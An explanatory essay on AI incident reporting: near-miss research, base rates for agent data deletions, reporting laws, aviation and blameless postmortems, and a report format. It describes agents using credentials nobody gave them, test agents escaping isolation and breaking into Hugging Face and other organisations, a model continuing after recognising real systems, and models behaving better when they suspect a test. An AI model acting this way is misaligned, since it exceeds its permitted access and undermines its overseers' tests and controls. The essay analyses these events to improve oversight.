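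A frightening description of a near miss seems to remove the false reassurance without adding much caution. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) compared people who read about a harmless near miss, one with obvious signs of harm, or none. Those who read about the harmless one were less likely to protect themselves than either of the other groups. In *Interpreting near misses*, a column for workplace safety specialists, Sandman (2014) also concludes from this research that people who hear about a near miss with obvious signs of harm take about as many precautions as people who hear about none.

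It is less clear why this happens or how much it affects real decisions. Dillon thinks a lucky escape changes how bad people imagine the consequences would be, not how likely they think the event is. The 2015 experiment suggests that a harmless escape makes people more optimistic in general. Dillon also describes a study of real evacuations that gives some reason for caution. In 1996, Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina after some residents had evacuated, and Hurricane Fran threatened the state later that year. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran.

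Sandman adds that being reassured by a near miss is sometimes reasonable. Another near miss is a warning if engineers already know that one in every 20 such events ends in disaster, but if they don't know the rate, each harmless case is some evidence that the danger is small. Suppose an agent has picked up a stray key 300 times and never done damage. If 1% of such cases caused damage, 300 harmless ones in a row would happen only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably lower. A dozen harmless cases are far weaker evidence, because even a rate of 20% would produce a dozen in a row about 7% of the time. This defence doesn't fit the rover or hurricane experiments well, since participants already had figures for the risk.

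An organisation's priorities seem to affect which near misses it recognises. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes a study of anomalies during unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA was more likely to identify near misses when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. A low count can therefore mean that an organisation is failing to recognise near misses. Similarly, an AI company that looks hard for near misses and publishes them could appear more dangerous than one that never looks.

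Managers may be able to help people recognize near misses. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) reports three studies with business students and with NASA managers and contractors. Messages that promoted accountability, the project's importance and risk aversion made both groups examine near misses more critically.

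The best-known near misses in this literature are the foam strikes on the space shuttle. Foam debris had hit the orbiter on at least seven launches before the strike that led to the loss of Columbia in 2003. Sandman points out that people search for warnings after an accident and seldom catalogue the ones that led to nothing. The earlier strikes seem to be obvious warnings in hindsight, but to judge what NASA should have concluded from them, an analyst would also need to know how many other faults kept recurring without ever destroying a shuttle. Tinsley writes that near misses precede many, if not most, man-made disasters, but an engineer deciding what to fix needs to know how many near misses are followed by a disaster.

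### Ten stories about permissions

The same gap can mislead anyone who looks for what publicised failures have in common. Suppose a researcher collects ten news stories about agents deleting data and finds that the agent had broad permissions in nine of them (these figures are invented). This finding would not show that broad permissions make a deletion nine times as likely.

Whether they do depends on how common broad permissions are among all agent runs, including the uneventful ones. Imagine that the ten stories came from a million runs:

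| Share of all runs with broad permissions | Publicised deletions with broad permissions | Publicised deletions with narrow permissions | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 in 300,000 runs (30 per million) | 1 in 700,000 runs (1.4 per million) | 21 |
| 85% | 9 in 850,000 runs (10.6 per million) | 1 in 150,000 runs (6.7 per million) | 1.6 |
| 95% | 9 in 950,000 runs (9.5 per million) | 1 in 50,000 runs (20 per million) | 0.5 |

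If 30% of runs have broad permissions, those runs are about 21 times as likely as other runs to end in a publicised deletion. If 85% do, they are only about 1.6 times as likely, and if 95% do, they look safer than the others. The ten stories would be identical in all three cases, so a researcher cannot tell which case applies by reading them more carefully. The total number of runs, a million here, does not affect the ratios.

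Ten stories is also a small sample. If the researcher had misread one and the true split was eight to two, the ratio at 85% would fall from 1.6 to 0.7, which reverses the conclusion. At 30% it would fall from 21 to about 9. Mistakes like this are likely because news reports are often vague about permissions. The AI Incident Database may not help, because nobody has applied any of its several classification schemes to every case.

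Publicity can also distort the ratio. An agent with broad permissions can destroy more data, and larger losses attract more reporters. If a deletion by such an agent is twice as likely to reach the news as one by an agent with narrower permissions, the ratio for all deletions is half the ratio for publicised ones, or about 0.8 when 85% of runs have broad permissions. Engineers may also give broad permissions mainly for long and difficult jobs, which have more chances to go wrong whatever the permissions are.

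The basic argument for narrow permissions, that they limit the damage an agent can do, is unaffected. The statistics matter when a company decides how much inconvenience to accept for narrower permissions, or whether better backups would prevent more losses for the same money.

### Where the missing number can come from

Companies that run agents could supply much of the missing information. A coding platform can count how many runs used each permission setting without reading what anyone asked the agent to do. It would have to explain what it counts as a run, because one user may give an agent a single command while another leaves it working overnight. One platform's figures may also be a poor guide to platforms with different customers.

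If nobody publishes complete figures, researchers can use a random sample of activity logs instead. With 1,000 randomly chosen runs, they can estimate the share that had broad permissions to within about three percentage points, which is easily enough to tell 85% from 30%. Epidemiologists use this shortcut for rare diseases when they compare people who have the disease with a sample of people who don't. This is much quicker than following a whole population until enough people fall ill.

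A sample of that size would almost certainly contain no publicised deletions, but it might contain near misses. Reviewers could count how often an agent used a key that nobody had given it, whether or not any damage followed. They should not rely on automated alerts to find such cases. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, though the share may be different for agents' mistakes. Reading logs also raises privacy problems, because people can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed.

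In a controlled test, the denominator is known because the testers decide how many times to run the agent. Suppose a developer runs two models through the same 1,000 scenarios and counts how often each one uses a key or file that nobody gave it. The older model does so in 400 scenarios and the newer one in 30. That is a large improvement, and news stories could not have measured it. If a third model did so in 33 scenarios, the difference between it and the newer model could easily be due to chance.

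Such rates don't translate directly into real use. Testers choose scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave, and ordinary jobs may rarely provide one. Suppose that one real job in 1,000 resembles the test scenarios and that the model behaves the same way in both. The newer model's rate of 3% would then mean 3 cases in every 100,000 jobs. If one job in 20 did, it would mean 150. Sampled logs could show which assumption is closer, so the two methods work better together.

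The model may also behave differently in a test. Some models have written during a test that they suspected they were being tested. If a model behaves better when its input looks like a test, the test rate will be lower than the rate in real use. Real users' permissions, instructions and half-forgotten access keys also differ from those in the test, which could push the rate either way. Using an outside credential doesn't always cause harm, so an analyst can't read 3% as the share of jobs that end in an incident.

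### What one severe case can establish

One well-documented incident is enough to refute a claim that a failure can't happen, however rare the failure turns out to be. Railway's chief executive thought the PocketOS deletion should have been impossible, but the command worked.

One case can also reveal a mechanism that others can test. Anyone who doubts the story of the 48,000 files can build a test folder with pointers to disposable files, ask an agent to clear it out, and repeat this a hundred times. The results would be useful even if the original post got some details wrong, and they would show how often the failure happens in that situation, which the post could not.

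A single incident is often weak evidence against a claim that a failure is rare. Suppose a developer estimates the risk of a serious deletion at one in a million runs, and a firm suffers one within its first 10,000 runs. If the developer is right, the chance of that was about 1%, so the claim looks false. But if 1,000 firms have each done 10,000 runs, we should expect about ten deletions among them even if the developer is right. An analyst who heard about this firm only because of its deletion learns very little about the rate. The deletion would be much stronger evidence if the analyst had chosen the firm before it happened.

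How much the incident rate matters depends on how much effort the remedy takes. Keeping a copy of important files where the agent can't reach them takes little effort and also protects against failing disks and careless employees, so one severe case is reason enough to do it. Requiring a person to approve every command takes much more work, so a company considering it after reading ten alarming stories should first find out how many runs ended without an incident.

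## Writing and filing the report

Other people can learn from an incident only if somebody writes it up. Some companies also have to file a report by law, though most of these laws are new. Wei and Heim (2025) found in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU required reports about general-purpose AI. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

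### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A provider must report a "serious incident", meaning one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers have up to 2 days to report an infrastructure disruption, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident.

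An indirect link between an AI system and the harm is enough to make an incident reportable under the EU AI Act. In an example the law firm Latham & Watkins cites from the European Commission's draft guidance, an AI system analyses a medical case wrongly, and the patient is harmed only after a later clinical decision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so providers need to check which duties already apply to their product.

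Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets firmer deadlines, including 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and calls for a root cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues noted that the code's third draft did not explain how to do this analysis or what information to base it on.

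California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

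The OECD's common framework is a voluntary set of 29 criteria for describing an incident. It covers more about causes than the state laws do.

| Rule | Must harm have occurred? | Do near misses count? | Deadline | Causal information sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Yes | No | 2, 10 or 15 days | A likely cause at first, root causes in the final report |
| EU code of practice | Usually, though a serious security breach also counts | Not alone, but related ones belong in the report | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Chain of events and root cause analysis |
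| California's SB 53 | For three of four categories | Only some cases of deception | 15 days, or 24 hours | Little beyond a short summary |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 72 hours | Little beyond a short summary |
| OECD framework | Yes | No, the OECD calls them hazards | None | Direct causes and contributing factors, such as human error or overreliance |

None of these rules would clearly require a report on the cottage firm's deletion. A coding agent is not normally a high-risk system, nobody was hurt, and six days of lost bookings is probably not "serious harm to property". In the EU, though, data protection law might require the firm to report the loss of customers' data. The second firm's lucky escape falls outside all of these rules. A public record built from compulsory reports would therefore have the same gap as one built from news stories, because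 both select incidents for their severe outcomes.

Some serious events may fall outside the state laws too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena doubt that SB 53 required a report. It is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or simply used every available means to finish the task, and whether the break-in showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the law also requires. A company would often have to investigate before it knew whether it had to report, although reporting is meant to produce that information.

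Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report when an event could change what governments or the public believe about the risks, for example because a safeguard failed or a model did something unexpected. This would cover near misses that the current definitions exclude. Companies would have to judge what counts as unexpected, so regulators would need to give examples.

### Whether the AI Act covers models in testing

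Anthropic reviewed its own test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. It published the review nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

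The European Commission had not opened a formal investigation into OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described the EU as already investigating both companies in October. But a Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could begin in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

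The main legal dispute is over an exemption for research. MLex (2026) explains that the Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" of models that are not on the market or in service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how it applies when a supposedly contained test reaches real systems.

The Commission holds that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) contrasts this with the doubts of Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, who points out that the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases.

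The Hugging Face case is harder because it involved more than one model. Arnold and Llerena describe a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the unreleased model was the main driver. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Soares reports that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an earlier escape, in May. If that report was required, the exemption cannot cover every test that goes wrong.

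The exemption may also make the legal status of a decision depend on luck. Suppose two developers test similar models in environments with the same unnoticed opening to the internet, and only one model finds it. If contact with real systems brings a test under the Act, the developer whose model found the opening has broken the rules and the other has done exempt research, although both took the same precautions. A containment standard for all tests of powerful models would treat both developers alike.

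### How aviation separates learning from punishment

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood what air traffic control had cleared them to do. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

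The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over as a neutral party. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA's analysts read each report, sometimes telephone the reporter, and remove the names before adding the report to a public database.

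A reporter also gets limited immunity. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot:

- filed the report within ten days
- broke the rule by accident
- has had no other violation in the past five years.

The immunity does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names left in.

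Because accidents are excluded, a pilot's protection depends partly on the outcome. If two pilots misread the same instruction and one hits a mountain, only the other can claim immunity. The exclusion has a practical basis, since investigators will examine an accident anyway, whereas a near miss may stay secret unless somebody chooses to report it.

Accident investigators work separately from those who assign liability. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents. In the United States, lawyers cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a claim for damages, though they can use much of the factual material its investigators collect. Victims can still sue and the FAA can still punish, but they have to make their own cases.

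NASA's aviation safety reporting system has received more than two million reports since 1976 and now gets roughly 100,000 a year. These figures show that people use the system, but not how many crashes it has prevented. Flying became much safer over the same period, but aircraft, training and collision warnings also improved, and there was no similar country without such a system to compare against. The reports also cannot measure how common an error is, because people choose whether to send them.

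There is better evidence that people report more when reporters are protected. Denmark introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting in 2001, and its air traffic control service went from about 15 reports a year to more than 900. The scheme also makes reporting compulsory, and people can be punished for failing to report, so protection may not explain the whole increase.

### No-blame reviews in software engineering

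Software companies have borrowed the idea for their reviews of outages, called blameless postmortems. Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* describes the working assumption that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. The reviewers write a timeline, look for weaknesses in the system and assign repairs. Google's example postmortem has a heading for where the team got lucky, so reviewers also record near misses within an incident.

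GitLab, a platform for storing code, published a review of this kind in 2017. An engineer trying to repair a copy of the company's database late at night had deleted data from the live server by mistake. GitLab lost about six hours of changes, partly because several of its backup methods had not been working. In the review, GitLab did not name the engineer and examined why nobody had noticed that the backups were failing.

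A review that assumes good intentions may miss real carelessness. Employers can deal with carelessness in a separate process, but employees then need to trust that the review won't be used in that process. Most of the evidence that blameless reviews prevent outages comes from the experience of companies that use them.

### The dispute over no-blame reporting

No-blame reporting protects people who report an error from punishment so that others can learn from the error. Its supporters argue that people withhold information when they fear blame. In 1996 the management researcher Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital units and found more recorded drug errors in those where nurses felt able to discuss mistakes. The most likely explanation is that nurses in the other units were hiding errors, although eight units is a small sample.

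Anthropic's review is a good example from AI. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. If the company had not searched its own records, the public might never have known. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin that search two days later and publish what it found. Publishing also has drawbacks. The Commission is considering proceedings against both companies, and The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena. A competitor that never looked through its old test runs would have avoided this scrutiny for now.

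Critics reply that no-blame reporting can shield profitable companies and fail the people those companies harm. In 2007, for example, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed crack inspections on 46 aircraft. It did so through a program that spares companies penalties if they disclose a problem and fix it promptly. Southwest kept flying the planes for days afterwards, and an FAA supervisor allowed it. The case became public after two FAA inspectors raised the alarm, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

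Confidential reports can also leave victims without an explanation. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to require companies to publish what their engineers asked an agent to do and what the agent did. If reports were fully confidential, Hugging Face would depend on OpenAI for that information.

The two sides are often talking about different people. The best evidence for protection concerns individuals, such as pilots, controllers and nurses, who can lose a career over an honest mistake and whose errors may be known only to them. A company that profits from an agent, by contrast, can insure itself, pay compensation and spread the cost over its customers, and it may already have weighed a possible fine against the cost of precautions. But companies hide information too, and protecting an engineer from dismissal achieves little if the company's lawyers keep the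 engineer's report secret.

### Protected reports with separate enforcement

One compromise is to send reports to a body that cannot punish anyone, while a regulator investigates with its own powers. Filing a report would not give the company immunity, but the regulator would have to prove its case from other records. This costs more because two organisations may examine the same event. The regulator may also find it hard to ignore a report that it knows exists.

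In the EU, the AI Office both receives incident reports and has enforcement powers, although, as act legal notes, the Commission states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The FAA was in a similar position in 1975, when pilots did not trust its reporting scheme. Trust matters less for incidents that companies are legally required to report, but a company can still decide how hard to look for them.

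Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies report in anonymised and aggregated form, so that governments get the information without punishing anyone for finding a problem. They also want minimum standards for risk assessments. Without such standards, a company that has to report only what its assessments reveal has an incentive to do them poorly.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, proposes a mix of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Companies would have to report near misses as well as harm. Voluntary reports could come from people who know about a problem but have no duty to report it, and citizen reports from members of the public who experience or see a problem. Each type could cover gaps in the others, since customers may notice problems that a company hides but cannot see near misses inside it.

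Citizen reports about agents would often be vague. For example, a holidaymaker whose booking disappeared would know about the loss but not that an agent had caused it. Sidhu and colleagues found little work on helping people without technical knowledge to report. A short form with questions only about what happened and when, followed by a request for the company's records, would probably work better than asking the holidaymaker to name a cause.

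The best arrangement probably protects individuals who promptly report honest mistakes and keeps companies liable for compensation. Lawmakers could reduce the fine, but not the compensation owed to victims, for a company that found and reported the problem itself. Deliberate violations and concealment would get no protection.

### A report format that guards against hindsight

Legal forms are mostly designed to identify an incident and its harm. A report from which others can learn also needs to show what people knew beforehand. The following format gives each of the errors described earlier its own safeguard:

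| Field | Error it guards against | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions before the harm, with dates and what each person knew | Treating later knowledge as if people had it earlier | Evidence from documents of the time |
| Events and harm, with each statement marked as fact or inference | Mistaking a plausible story or an agent's apology for a finding | Evidence for the facts, reasoning for the inferences |
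| Luck that made the harm larger or smaller | Judging a decision by its result | Mostly evidence, with some reasoning about what else could have happened |
| Foresight estimate | Exaggerating how predictable the harm was | Reasoning from the dated evidence |
| Rejected explanations | Seeing the outcome as inevitable, or settling on the first cause found | Reasoning, with the evidence against each explanation |
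| Similar runs that ended well | Learning only from failures | Evidence from counts or sampled logs |
| Revisions | Repeating early mistakes after better evidence appears | Evidence for each change, with the reason for it |

For the cottage firm, the entries might read like this (the details are invented):

- **Decisions:** "3 March: an employee saved the live key in the project folder. 9 June: the engineer switched off approvals, after a dozen jobs without trouble. The engineer did not know about the key."
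- **Events and harm:** "Fact: the agent sent a delete command with the live key at 10:42 (hosting platform's log). Inference: it took the database for the test copy (reasoning trace)."
- **Luck:** "The test password had expired the night before. A backup happened to be six days old. The firm made one every week."
- **Foresight estimate:** "A reviewer who did not know the outcome put the risk of altering the wrong system at 1 in 500. The analyst, who did, put it at 1 in 50."
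- **Rejected explanations:** "The engineer named the live database by mistake. Rejected, because the prompt asks for 'the test system'."
- **Similar runs:** "Two of 1,000 earlier clean-up jobs with approvals off altered the wrong system. Nobody recorded how many of the folders contained a live key."
- **Revisions:** "2 July: the developer supplied test results in which the model often looked for another key after a failed login. The section on what the developer knew has changed."

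The report describes the decisions before the harm because a reader who starts with 40,000 deleted records is likely to judge every earlier choice by that loss. Most readers will know the ending from the headline, though, and nobody has tested whether this order helps them. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same report, one with the harm first and one with the decisions first, and comparing how they rate the engineer. The foresight estimate is the field with the best experimental support, provided that the person who makes it doesn't know the outcome.

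The dated record is also useful when a company and its critics agree on the facts. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in describes two early signals. In late May, an internal team saw that models were reaching the internet from their test environment. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

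The May signal looks serious even without hindsight because it showed that the isolation had already failed. That was a good reason to stop and repair it, whatever happened next. The June alert is harder to judge without knowing what the staff on call could see, whether anyone had told them about May, and how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. A report that listed these facts beside each decision would let readers criticise the May decision without assuming that the June one was equally bad.

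Alignment researchers, who study how to make models behave as people intend, need the similar runs and rejected explanations most. If a model damaged the wrong system because its instructions were false, the remedy may be better instructions, whereas a model that recognised the mistake and carried on may need different training. Researchers can't tell which of these happened from a report that describes only the damage.

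### Comparison with an existing template

The template by Sidhu and colleagues already includes some of these safeguards. Reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. One field is for describing what the system did, with an instruction to avoid causal explanations, and another is for suspected causes. Each report is an initial, follow-up or final version, and a shared number connects the versions.

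The template has no field for decisions made before the incident. Its timeline begins when the incident first occurred, so the cottage firm's key, saved months earlier, could appear only among the suspected causes. The field for known limitations and safety measures could hold earlier warnings, but reporters don't have to say when anyone learned of them. The template also has no fields for a foresight estimate, rejected explanations or runs that ended well. Reporters fill in the harm before the causes. They can mark a date as "estimated", but they have no similar way to mark a statement about the agent's reasoning as an inference.

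A company could complete most of the template within two days. Many of its answers are tick-boxes, which keeps reports consistent and would let researchers compare thousands of them by computer. The longer format would take weeks and produce text that is hard to quantify. The template would work well as the first report, and the longer format as the final one for incidents that justify the effort. A few randomly chosen near misses should also get the longer report, or the detailed reports will all be about disasters.

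### Anthropic's review against this format

Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests is more informative than most public accounts, especially about similar runs. The company examined 141,006 runs and found six, or about 1 in 23,500, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. These six runs came from three separate incidents. But the review does not give the number of runs in which the internet connection was actually open. If it was open in only 60, the models broke into real systems in a tenth of the runs where they could have. Without that number, readers can't tell how often the models do this when they have the chance.

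The dated record is detailed from the start of Anthropic's review but much thinner for the period before the harm. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, identified the incidents the next day and notified the organisations it could reach on 27 July. It attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environments, but does not say when the misunderstanding occurred or who was supposed to check the connection. An outsider therefore cannot judge how careful either company was.

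Anthropic only partly separates facts from inferences. It uses phrases such as "we believe" for some conclusions, and warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison between models. Elsewhere it states as fact what Claude believed about its surroundings, although the evidence is Claude's written reasoning. In one incident that reasoning was mixed. Claude considered that it might be on the real internet and recognised that its plan would then be wrong, but persuaded itself that it was not.

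The review lists precautions that could have prevented the incidents, such as checking every route to the internet before a test, but it does not record whether anyone had proposed them beforehand or how likely the faults they guard against had seemed.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the prompt had told the models that they had no internet access. This rival explanation suits a company that sells the models, but the review also includes evidence against it. In all four runs of one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real, but that did not make it stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The false instructions therefore explain how the attacks began better than why they continued.

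A summary can easily obscure whether a model meant to escape. The OECD's AI-written summary, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), mentions a misconfiguration but also refers to AI systems "escaping test environments". According to Anthropic, no model deliberately tried to escape. A researcher who relied on the summary might count the case as evidence that models try to escape.

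Anthropic handled revisions to its review well. It promised to update the review, and added a dated correction on 3 August because it had given the wrong name for the test in OpenAI's incident. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that dated corrections keep a record of what an organisation knew and why its account changed, whereas a silent change would be a failure of reporting. Anthropic also planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which would have access to all the transcripts.

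Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture". This is a sensible way to get repairs done, because neither company has to wait for the other to admit fault. But it doesn't determine who was at fault, which the three organisations may need to know to claim compensation. METR could help by establishing when the connection was first opened, who was responsible for checking it, and how many of the 141,006 runs had access to the internet.
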